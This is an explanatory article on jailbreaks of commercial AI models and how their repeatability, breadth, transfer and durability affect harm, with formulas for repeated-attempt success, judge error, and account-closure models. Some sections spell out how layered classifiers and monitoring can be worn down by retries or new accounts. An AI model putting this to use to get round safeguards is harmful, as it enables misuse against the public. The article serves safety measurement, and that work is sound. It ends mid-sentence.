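# Repeatable jailbreaks: how reproducibility affects the severity of AI content-protection failures

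## What content protections are and what it means to bypass them repeatably

A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way to get prohibited output from an AI model despite its maker's protections. The models discussed here are large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and write text or code in response to requests. Their makers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, forbid some uses, such as getting help with fraud, hacking or weapons, or making sexual material about real people. They enforce these rules with safety training, automated filters, account monitoring and limits on access, which together make up a model's content protections.

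Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic expects to stop every jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant. Companies therefore have to decide which bypasses matter, and much of that judgement depends on whether a bypass works again. A prompt that produced one bad answer by luck is a smaller problem than one that works on demand for anyone who pastes it in.

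### The layers a request passes through

A request to a commercial model goes through several checks, and so does the answer. Anthropic calls this "defense in depth", meaning that each mechanism is imperfect alone but together they make misuse much harder. The details vary by product and some checks run in parallel, but they usually start with the account and end with the log.

One layer of protection controls what each account holder may use, before they enter any prompt. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, in September 2026. The accompanying safety document, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes special access for vetted security researchers and life-science organisations, and a stricter setting for accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk. This layer fails when someone steals an approved account or a vetted user goes beyond the approved work. It can also fail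 when the company doesn't know enough about its users. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, and Anthropic cut off all users because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time.

The next protection is the input classifier, a smaller automated system that checks the request and blocks it if it looks prohibited. Classifiers can miss a prohibited request or block a harmless one. A missed request reaches the model, which may still refuse it, so a miss is not yet a jailbreak. Anthropic set Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Understanding AI reports in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* that the question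 "What is protein?" set off the filters the day after Fable 5's launch.

The third layer is the model itself, which companies train to decline prohibited requests. It fails when it complies or when it gives the user part of what they wanted along with warnings. OpenAI runs its main jailbreak tests on the model without the classifiers that surround it in the finished product, and states that these tests measure only one layer. A bypass that succeeds in such a test may never get a prohibited answer to a customer.

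An output classifier then checks the answer. Astra has a two-tier system for biology and cybersecurity. A fast classifier picks out conversations on those subjects, and a slower model, trained to reason about OpenAI's policy, judges the answer and blocks it if it falls into a high-risk category. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a check on the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while writing). This check can pause the answer partway through until a separate check clears it. Google similarly recommends that developers use input filters against attempts to get around the policy and output classifiers to catch what safety training misses.

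Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% on an unguarded model to 4.4%, by its own measurement. These classifiers checked the question and answer separately, which was a weakness because an answer can look innocent until someone reads it beside the question. Anthropic replaced the two filters with one that covers the whole exchange, and successful attempts by human testers fell by more than half. A jailbreak succeeds only when the output classifier also fails and the prohibited text reaches the user.

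Companies also review usage records after a model has answered. At OpenAI, accounts that reach a risk threshold may go to a deeper automated review and in some cases to a human reviewer. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can study and fix jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says this policy has real drawbacks with customers. Such review cannot undo the first harmful answer, but it can help prevent later ones. It fails when nobody connects the requests, perhaps because each looked acceptable by itself.

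An outsider cannot always tell which layer stopped a request, or whether any did. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 launched with a restriction that weakened its answers to requests for help building frontier AI models, without telling the user. A day after the launch, following an outcry, Anthropic said it would openly pass such requests to Opus 4.8. While the restriction was hidden, someone testing a bypass could have counted a deliberately poor answer as a success.

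### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ in who wants the bad result, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In a jailbreak, the user wants the prohibited output, and any victims are other people. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in something the user's AI system will read, such as a web page or a document, and the system follows them against the user's interest, for example by sending private files to a stranger. The user is then the victim and may never find out about the attack.

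In practice, people use these terms less neatly. Real Python, a site for programmers, and OpenAI both distinguish direct prompt injection, in which the user supplies the instructions, from indirect prompt injection, in which a third party does. Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking whenever the user wants prohibited output. Someone who gets a shop's customer-service bot to write love poems has overridden the shop's instructions but has not bypassed a content protection, because love poems are not prohibited output. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute (NIST, 2025) also lists direct injection, indirect injection and misuse violations separately, according to the OECD's summary.

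OpenAI estimates an attack success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 1,810 indirect injection attacks from the testing firm Gray Swan, with 15 attempts allowed per scenario. These figures do not measure how easily a user can jailbreak either model, although jailbreak studies also report an attack success rate.

### Why a request that worked can fail the next time

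A language model usually gives different outputs for the same input. It writes its answer in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step the model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, and higher settings give unlikely tokens a better chance. If a model has an 85% chance of starting a refusal to a prohibited request and a 15% chance of starting an answer, sending that request twenty times will produce mostly refusals and an occasional answer.

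Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often this happens. The study put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Another model graded each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one grade over the 20 runs. Some of this variation was only between refusals and partial answers. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of requests with changing grades fell from 24.9% to 11.4%, so for about one request in nine, a model complied fully on some runs and refused or answered only partially on others.

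Even at temperature 0, 5% to 12% of requests still changed grade. Tiny rounding differences in the processors that run the models probably explain some of these changes, and inconsistent grading explains others. In at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 changes at temperature 0, the grader had given different marks to identical texts.

The unstable requests clustered where the rule is vague. Larsen roughly sorted the requests by keyword and found that 89% of the 112 requests for copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. All four models are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They ran without surrounding classifiers, and the requests included no bypass. The percentages may therefore be quite different for a commercial product, although drawing each token at random produces variation there too.

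The product also changes. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for older models may reflect later versions than the ones it launched, so a model can change while its name stays the same. Anthropic warns that Fable 5's classifiers might change in response to feedback, and over several weeks it rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier to let harmless questions through. The question about protein was already getting a normal answer by the time Understanding AI published its article. Two people who send the same request at the same time may also face different protections if OpenAI has put one of their accounts on the stricter setting.

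When a tester cannot repeat a bypass, the cause may therefore be random variation in the model's output, a repaired filter, a new version of the model, or a flag on the account. A single retry cannot show which, and working out how many attempts would be enough requires statistics.

### Five meanings of "reproducible"

Calling a bypass reproducible tells readers little unless they know what was repeated and under which conditions. The word has at least five meanings in discussions of jailbreaks, and an invented example helps distinguish them. A football club runs a chatbot for its supporters, with protections meant to stop it from insulting anyone. One supporter finds a wording that gets it to insult the club's goalkeeper.

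In the plainest sense, a bypass is repeatable if the same request works again. The supporter sends the same message 100 times in one evening and gets an insult 90 times, a success rate of 90%. That rate is for that account and that evening's version of the chatbot.

Breadth is the range of requests a bypass works on. The supporter tries the same wording with the referee, the manager and eighteen other people in place of the goalkeeper, and the chatbot declines every time, so this bypass is narrow. A wording that worked on all of them, and for threats as well as insults, would come close to a universal jailbreak, a term that companies define slightly differently. Breadth and success rate are easy to confuse when a study gives only an average. A bypass that scores 50% over twenty requests may work half the time on each of them, or every time on ten and never on the other ten.

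Transfer means that the bypass works on other models. A rival club's chatbot runs on a different company's model, and there the supporter's wording yields 3 insults in 100 attempts. Published figures give a rough idea of how much results can vary between models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, refused 59%. This evidence is indirect because the figures average over many attacks instead of tracking one attack across models. They may also overstate Astra's resistance, since OpenAI says the prompts in the system card's fixed jailbreak tests came from attempts to beat earlier models.

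A bypass may also work for its discoverer and hardly anyone else, because that person is good at rewording a prompt when the first attempt fails. The supporter in the example doesn't need that skill. Ten friends who know nothing about language models paste the message in, and nine of them get their insult at once. Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks that combines a bypass's success rate and the skill it requires into one score, "ease of weaponization". A bypass that works on the first or second try scores high, and one that takes skilled prompting and many retries scores low. A separate score covers how easily someone could get hold of the technique.

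Bypasses also differ in durability, meaning how long they keep working. In the invented case, the bypass stops working within a month because the chatbot's supplier updates a classifier. In a real case, researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's protections in June 2026, and Anthropic trained a new classifier within weeks. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during routine coding. An old bypass can return when a company releases a new model, so OpenAI retests known jailbreaks. It reports no material regressions for Astra on those it retested.

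The goalkeeper wording is strong on success rate and ease of use, but weak on breadth, transfer and durability. Suppose another supporter finds a second wording that works only 5 times in 100, but works on any name and on the rival club's chatbot. Anyone can copy it from a fan forum and use it, and it still works at the end of the season. In a demonstration to the club's board, the first wording would look far worse because it produces nine insults in ten attempts. But the second could fill the forum with insults about every player in the league, because anyone willing to send the message twenty times will probably get at least one.

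## Measuring how reliably a bypass works

The success rate of a bypass, p, is the share of attempts that yield the prohibited output. In the football example, p was 90% for the goalkeeper wording and 5% for the second wording. Published rates are harder to interpret because researchers allow different numbers of attempts and disagree about which answers count as successes.

### Repeated attempts

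A bypass with a p of 5% fails 95% of the time on a single attempt. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the next, two attempts both fail with probability 0.95 × 0.95, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one succeeds:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success (p), ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success and fifty give 92%. The first success takes twenty attempts on average (1/p), and a user who wants to be 95% sure of at least one success needs 59 attempts.

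Even very low success rates add up over repeated attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate that a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The number 392 comes from an earlier study that compared two attacks on Meta's Llama 2 model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first attack, the earlier researchers collected 392 answers to each request and graded the most promising one. For the second, they collected only one answer. The difference in success rates therefore doesn't show which attack is stronger.

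The same team also tested repetition without any bypass. They sent 160 requests from a published comparison of jailbreaks, unaltered, 50 times each to a small version of Llama 2. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. The published comparison had reported 31% for the same requests sent once, and 88% for the best of its 17 jailbreaks with about 50 attempts. The two groups used different graders, so the 83% and the 88% are only roughly comparable, but much of an elaborate jailbreak's apparent strength may come from the number of attempts.

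Larsen found something similar on newer small models, also using requests that involved no bypass. In 454 of about 3,500 pairings of a model with a request, the model complied fully at least once in 20 runs. In the other 87%, it never did. For half of the 454 pairings, a user could expect full compliance within two attempts, and for 69% within five.

The formula assumes that nothing changes between attempts, which is often untrue of a commercial product. For example, OpenAI may move an account to its stricter setting after a series of suspicious requests, which makes later attempts less likely to succeed than the first. A user can get around this by spreading the attempts over several accounts, but that takes more effort than pasting the same message again.

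### Why an average misleads

Testers usually try a bypass on a list of requests and report the average success rate. Suppose half the requests on a list succeed 10% of the time and the other half never succeed. The average is 5%, the same as for a list on which every request succeeds 5% of the time. The table gives, for each case, the share of requests that yield at least one prohibited answer.

| Attempts per request | Every request succeeds 5% of the time | Half succeed 10% of the time, half never |
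|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

The second bypass works on only half of requests, and those take ten attempts on average. Nearly all of them succeed within fifty attempts, and no number of further attempts will make it work on the rest.

In real tests, success rates vary between requests. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful requests on two Llama 2 models under 49 different settings, collecting 49 answers to each request per setting. The average success rate on a single attempt stayed near 20% under most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the settings made the output more random. Success became less likely on many requests, while others went from almost no chance to a small one. These changes cancelled out in the average, but even a small chance per attempt makes at least one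 success in 49 much more likely.

Unevenness also makes it hard to forecast what a persistent user could achieve. The obvious method is to try each request 100 times, put its observed success rate into the formula, and average the results. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested this method on 159 requests, using three attacks, two models and two automated graders. Its forecasts for 1,000 attempts were off by 12.04 percentage points on average, and were nearly always too low.

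The forecasts were too low because the obvious method assumes that a request that failed 100 times will always fail. A request with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of failing 100 times in a row, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

Feng and colleagues instead assume that the success rates of the different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape, and the researchers estimate both from the test results. For a large number of attempts N, they derive this approximation:

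share of requests with at least one success ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

C is a constant that depends on α and β. If α is 0.4, making ten times as many attempts leaves about 40% of the previously unanswered requests unanswered. A tester who had 30% of requests unanswered after 100 attempts would expect about 12% after 1,000. This method was wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average.

A beta distribution gives every request some chance of success, so the forecast always approaches 100% with enough attempts. That forecast would be wrong for the second bypass in the table, where half the requests never work, and for any product whose classifier blocks certain requests every time. The two models in the experiment, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini, are also far behind current products.

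The experiment also showed that the ranking of two attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on a single attempt but better by the fifteenth. A company that tested each attack once and blocked the higher-scoring one first could leave the more dangerous one working.

Companies also receive many different requests that users send only once each. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the success rate of request i. If 10,000 requests each have a 0.01% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. In a test of a few hundred such requests, probably none would succeed.

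In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict these rare failures for several Claude models. Most of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest success rates, and the researchers found that the highest rate in a sample rises predictably as the sample grows. They used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure. With that margin, a forecast of 1% could mean a true risk of 0.1% or 10%. The forecasts are accurate enough for a company to see that a failure is likely after release, but not to predict how many will occur.

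### How many trials a claim needs

A tester has to estimate p, the bypass's true success rate, from a count of successes. Seven successes in ten attempts suggest a rate of 70%, but a bypass that works half the time would do at least that well in 17% of such tests. Some decisions depend on this difference. For example, OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, requires a 50% success rate for some reports.

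Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range of true rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. A method for 95% intervals produces ranges that contain the true rate about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval, which Larsen uses, suits small samples. Its two ends are:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Seven successes in ten give an interval of about 40% to 89%, which includes 50%, so the test doesn't establish that the bypass works more than half the time. Thirty-five successes in 50 give the same observed rate, 70%, but a narrower interval of about 56% to 81%. A bypass with a true rate of 50% would succeed 35 or more times in only about one in 300 tests of 50 trials.

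A bypass that sometimes works can also fail many times in a row. One that succeeds 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 100 consecutive trials, so a tester who sees no success in 100 trials can't rule out a rate of about 3%. At that rate, fifty more attempts would have a 78% chance of producing at least one success. As a rule of thumb, after n failures and no successes, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n. A company checking a repair would need about 3,000 failures and no successes to bring that limit down to 0.1%.

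The number of trials needed depends on what the tester wants to know. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that one run gave the same grade as the majority of 20 runs for 92.5% of requests. Agreement rose to 95.1% with the majority of three runs and to 97.8% with the majority of ten. Larsen recommends at least three runs per request for ordinary safety tests. Three runs can show what a model usually does, but they are too few to find rare failures. If a model has a 15% chance of answering a request, the majority grade will usually be a refusal, but a user who sends the request 20 times has about a 96% chance of getting an answer.

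The intervals also assume that each trial adds independent evidence. Fifty attempts at one request don't show whether the bypass works on other requests, and ten attempts at each of five requests test it only on those five. To claim that a bypass works across a prohibited area, a tester needs to try many different requests and repeat each one.

Reporting only the best result causes another error. Suppose someone tries twenty wordings ten times each, and every one has a true success rate of 50%. There is a 98% chance that at least one wording succeeds seven or more times out of ten. If the tester reports only that wording, it will seem more reliable than it is. The tester can avoid this error by picking a wording first and then counting its successes in new trials.

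### What counts as a success

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a plan to defraud a shop, and it replies "Of course!" followed by three vague sentences. A tester who counts every answer that isn't a refusal would record a success. Another might call it a partial answer. A third, who requires an answer as detailed as an unprotected model's, would record a failure.

Counting partially successful answers as successes can more than double the measured success rate. *JADES* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected answers that five jailbreaks had drawn from four models, and three people graded each of 400 answers as failed, partially successful or successful. By majority verdict, 145 answers failed, 138 were partially successful and 117 were successful. The success rate is 64% if partial successes count and 29% if they don't.

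Researchers also disagree about whether an answer has to be correct to count as a successful jailbreak. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated graders, rates answers from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counts 3 (partial compliance) or higher as harmful. Its human graders looked for willingness to comply, so malicious code could count even if it would never run. Chu and colleagues ask whether the answer would actually accomplish the harmful task. A confident, detailed and entirely wrong answer would get a high grade in the first study and a low one in the second.

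The better standard probably depends on the harm. *SceneJailEval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that truthfulness is irrelevant to hate speech, and it uses different criteria for each of 14 kinds of situation. An insult can hurt its target whether or not it is accurate, but instructions for a technical crime are much less useful if they are wrong. Even a failed attempt to follow them may injure someone, though.

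Jailbreaks can make a model's answers less accurate, but newer tests found only a small loss in a strong model. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions on subjects such as mathematics, where they could check the answers, and then used jailbreaks to get around the refusals. Accuracy fell by as much as 92%. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and 7.7% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. Their tests were multiple-choice, so they don't show how well a jailbroken model would write a long set of instructions. Even so, the results make it unsafe to assume that a jailbreak will make a strong model's answers useless.

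Including requests that are not prohibited can also distort a success rate. Some of the 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues took from the published comparison were of this kind, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. The team judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules for one of the ten requests about political activities. They considered seven others borderline and two plainly acceptable. The published comparison had reported a success rate of over 80% in that category and presented it as a failure of OpenAI's protections.

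### Errors by automated judges

Large tests produce too many answers for people to read (Larsen's produced 70,080), so researchers use automated judges. These are either classifiers trained for the task or general chat models with grading instructions. A judge can record a success where there was none (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative). Its precision is the share of its recorded successes that are real, and its recall is the share of real successes that it records.

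Chu and colleagues tested five older grading methods on their 400 answers. None agreed with the human graders more than 89% of the time when partial answers counted as successes. Three wrongly counted 11% to 13% of all answers as successes, which is about a third of the answers that people had marked as failures. The researchers suspect that these methods give credit for willingness to help even when the answer contains nothing usable.

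Their own judge, JADES, splits each harmful question into as many as five parts, scores how well the answer covers each part, and combines the scores, weighted by importance. Its verdicts matched the human graders' 98.5% of the time. For an attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, the usual benchmark gave a success rate of 93%, while JADES gave 69%, made up of 55% partial answers and 14% complete ones. The 14% is probably too low, because JADES had marked 41% of the complete answers in the human-graded set as partial. JADES's results also depend on the model that does the grading. Most of JADES runs on GPT-4o, and when the researchers substituted GPT-4.1, the verdicts often differed because GPT-4.1 refused to process some of the material.

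Other judges do much worse. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compares four of them with human grades on 6,642 answers from four open models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. Using several judges together didn't solve the problem, because they were sometimes almost unanimous in the wrong verdict.

This result is less alarming than it sounds because, to save labour, the researchers asked people to grade only answers that another automated judge had already marked as harmful. That removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, and left the answers most likely to confuse a judge. Chu and colleagues drew their 400 answers at random, which may partly explain why the older methods did better on them.

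Judges can also miss most of the real successes. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested a dedicated classifier and three chat models on the same answers. The classifier had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835, so it found nearly all the real successes, but about one in six of those it reported was false. The chat models had similar or higher precision, from 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.65 down to 0.06. The model with the lowest recall would find only 6 of every 100 real successes and make a dangerous bypass look almost harmless. The paper is a preprint by a single author at a company, so the exact figures need confirmation.

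Some judges give different verdicts on the same response. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) found on small test sets that requiring ten harmful verdicts out of ten, instead of one, lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points, and traced the drop to randomness in the judge. A tester could easily mistake this randomness for unreliability in the bypass.

If a judge's error rates are known, it is possible to work out how far they distort the result. Let r be the judge's recall and f the share of failed attempts that it wrongly marks as successes:

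measured success rate = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this relation to show how a judge's errors can create an apparent difference between two models. In their example, a bypass works 50% of the time on both models, and the judge grades 80% of the answers correctly on both. On the first model, the judge rarely misses a success but passes many failures, for instance with r at 90% and f at 30%, and the measured rate is 60%. On the second, the judge is stricter, with r at 76% and f at 16%, and the measured rate is 46%. The second model looks safer although it is equally vulnerable. To compare two models, testers therefore need the judge's error rates on each one, not just its overall accuracy.

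False positives distort results most when a test allows many attempts. Suppose a bypass never works, but the judge wrongly marks a random 5% of its failures as successes. The measured success rate is 5% with one attempt, but 92% if the tester allows fifty attempts and counts any reported success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that, on one model, the attack with the highest measured success rate relied on generating a very large number of answers. It fell to last place when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision.

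Multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision removes the false positives, and dividing the result by the judge's recall accounts for the successes it missed. If a judge with the error rates of Gao's classifier reports a success rate of 50%, the corrected rate is about 43%. Testers must measure precision and recall on answers like the ones under test, which requires grading a sample by hand. The problem is much smaller for a report about a single bypass, because someone at the company can read all fifty answers.

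## Why repeatable bypasses do more harm than single ones

With a reliable bypass, each prohibited answer takes less time to get. If each attempt takes a minute, a bypass that works 90% of the time produces an answer in just over a minute on average, while one that works 5% of the time takes twenty minutes. The less reliable bypass also fails about nineteen times for every success, and any of those failures may alert the company.

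Even when a bypass makes answers easy to get, it is of limited use for a large project unless it works on many kinds of request. Someone planning an elaborate fraud may need a false company history, invoices, and letters to several kinds of victim. If a narrow bypass produces only the invoices, the user must find more bypasses or get the rest another way. A universal jailbreak can be used for the whole project, so the user only has to find one. In its draft framework for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic similarly distinguishes those that unblock minor behaviours from those that unblock a wide range of harmful outputs.

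Getting an answer to one harmful question is also far easier than getting answers to a whole set. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which people tried to bypass an early version of the company's classifiers and get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight. Those four averaged about 50 hours, and none took less than an estimated 33.

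With a recipe to follow, others can skip that search. If one of the four had published a method that anyone could copy, and a thousand people had used it, the 50 hours of searching would have averaged three minutes per user. The methods in the challenge were probably harder to copy than that. Even after answering seven questions, the testers needed at least three more hours of active work to answer the last one, so a beginner with written instructions might still have struggled.

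A bypass causes only some of the harm that follows it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful capability uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. If a search engine would have given the user the same answer, even a bypass that works every time adds almost nothing to that ability.

### Twenty answers on one account

A simple model shows how a low success rate can stop a long task while barely hindering a short one. The task needs m successful answers. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, and after each failure the company closes the account with probability d. An attempt therefore has probability (1 − p)(1 − d) of failing with the account left open, and probability (1 − p)d of failing and leading to closure.

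The user gets the first answer if an attempt succeeds before the account closes. That could happen on the first attempt, or on the second after one harmless failure, and so on. The sum of these chances is:

p + p(1 − p)(1 − d) + p[(1 − p)(1 − d)]² + … = p / [1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)]

To finish the task, the user has to do this m times:

chance of finishing on one account = {p / [1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)]}^m

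The table is for a task that requires 20 answers, where each failure has a 1% chance of closing the account. The second column gives the average number of attempts the task would take if the account stayed open.

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for 20 answers | Chance of getting one answer | Chance of getting all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 99.9% | 98% |
| 50% | 40 | 99% | 82% |
| 20% | 100 | 96% | 46% |
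| 10% | 200 | 92% | 18% |
| 5% | 400 | 84% | 3% |
| 1% | 2,000 | 50% | about 1 in a million |

At a 5% success rate, the user will probably get any single answer but will almost certainly lose the account before getting all twenty answers the project needs. Twenty successes come with about 380 failures, and on average one failure in a hundred closes the account. At a 90% success rate, the user can expect about two failures in the whole project.

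These results depend heavily on d, which is an invented number. If only one failure in a thousand closed the account, the user with the 5% bypass would finish 69% of the time. The true figure for commercial products is not public, and it may be low in some areas. Anthropic says in a February 2026 risk report that it has given less priority to searching past conversations for chemical and biological jailbreaks because it did not find the results "actionable enough".

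The formula also leaves out the possibility of opening new accounts. Someone who saves the answers and opens another account after each closure can continue, and at a 5% success rate would lose about four accounts on average before finishing. At a 90% success rate, they would rarely need a second account. A low success rate therefore protects the public only to the extent that the company makes new accounts hard to get.

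The formula also leaves out the chance that the company catches a successful answer in later review, which makes the reliable bypass look more effective than it is. If each success also had a 1% chance of closing the account, the user with the 90% bypass would finish about 81% of the time instead of 98%. The figure for the 5% bypass would stay near 3%, because almost all of its risk comes from failures.

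The model also assumes that every request has the same success rate and that every successful answer is correct. If the bypass never works on one of the twenty requests, the chance of finishing is zero, even if it always works on the other nineteen. If each answer has a 10% chance of containing a serious mistake that the user can't spot, the chance that all twenty are free of such mistakes is 12%. To be dangerous for a long task, a bypass therefore needs to work on every kind of request the task involves and produce accurate answers, as well as have a high success rate.

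### Anthropic's reasoning about weapons

Anthropic used similar reasoning when it decided which jailbreaks to guard against most strongly. In May 2025 it introduced protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) with its model Claude Opus 4. They apply to models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy requires these protections to withstand "persistent attempts to misuse" the model.

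After consulting the firm Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and others, Anthropic concluded that the most worrying weapons projects would last weeks or months. It expects a non-expert to need "substantial and persistent guidance" during that time, with dozens of queries, so one lucky answer would be of little use.

Anthropic therefore considers a jailbreak most dangerous when it works across questions in the prohibited area and leaves the model's answers about as detailed and correct as they would otherwise be. It calls such a jailbreak a "highly effective universal jailbreak". Both properties are matters of degree, so a jailbreak that covers more questions or damages the answers less gives the user more help.

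Anthropic considers a publicly known universal jailbreak the most likely route to a disaster. Most AI models at the time had no classifiers of this kind, and anyone could find a working jailbreak for those models by searching the internet. An attacker could also discover a universal jailbreak privately, buy one, misuse an account that Anthropic had exempted from the classifiers, or steal the model itself. These routes require more luck or resources, and Anthropic judged them all unlikely.

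Anthropic did not expect to prevent public universal jailbreaks entirely. It predicted that a highly effective one would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. By February 2026, it had not learned of any public universal jailbreak since the protections began. It did find non-public ones through its bug bounty and outside testers, and fixing them took longer than it had hoped.

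A jailbreak that works only occasionally is a serious obstacle for a user who needs advice after each step, because each question depends on how the last step went and the user is stuck whenever the jailbreak stops working. It is less of a problem for a user who can write all the questions in advance and ask them in one period when it works.

Anthropic says it does not know whether a non-expert could quickly get a detailed plan and then carry it out alone. It "provisionally excluded" this possibility from its main analysis and says its protection is weaker where a little guidance is enough. Anthropic expressed the same uncertainty in its report nine months later. The central premise, that serious attempts need sustained help, therefore remains an expert judgement.

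An Anthropic experiment offers some evidence of how much a jailbreak can damage a model's answers. Anthropic asked 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience to draft a plan for acquiring a virus, and biosecurity experts graded the plans. One group of eight had only internet search, a second used a model without protections, and a third used a protected model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The unprotected-model group did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did no better than the search-only group, even though it had an extra day because of technical problems.

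That jailbreak did get prohibited answers out of the model, so counting successes alone would have made it look dangerous. But groups of eight are too small to reveal a modest benefit, and Anthropic warns against assuming that all jailbreaks damage a model's performance this much. Zhu and colleagues found a small loss of accuracy in Claude Opus 4.6, which also suggests that newer models may give more usable answers when jailbroken.

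According to Anthropic, people in a similar trial who used Claude Opus 4 without protections scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who used only the internet. Even so, every participant made errors that the graders considered critical. The 38-point difference in average scores gives a rough idea of how much a jailbreak could help if it did not make the model's answers worse.

### From testers' hours to expected harm

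Anthropic's argument is about which kind of jailbreak is most dangerous and doesn't include an estimate of how much harm one would cause. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a way to estimate that harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes safety cases that rest on a model's lack of dangerous abilities from those that rest on protections. Clymer and colleagues address the second, harder kind, in which the model can help with serious harm and the developer has to show that its protections keep the risk acceptably low.

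Their example concerns novices, whom they define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the person spends more than two weeks on it. The developer and its results are imaginary.

The developer first measures how much work it takes to get around the protections. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the help someone would need to cause harm, and a paid red team tries to get the model to answer them. The developer tracks how each tester's number of successful requests grows with hours worked. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an unprotected model's answer), so vague answers don't count as full successes.

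Closing the testers' accounts would interrupt them too often, so the developer instead tells them when it would have closed an account and adds time to their totals. A separate group measures how long it takes to get a new account despite identity checks. An account closure therefore counts as a delay, whereas in the formula for twenty answers it ends the project.

The next step is to estimate how many people the extra work would deter. Experts estimate how long people would persist and how likely they would be to succeed after a given amount of time. The expected harm per year is:

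R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful attempt. The function f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The integral averages the chance of success over everyone who tries. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the harm the assistant adds.

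The testers' results enter through p(t). With an unprotected assistant, a person who makes Q requests a day takes r/Q days to make r requests. If getting past the protections for those requests takes an additional time E(r), then:

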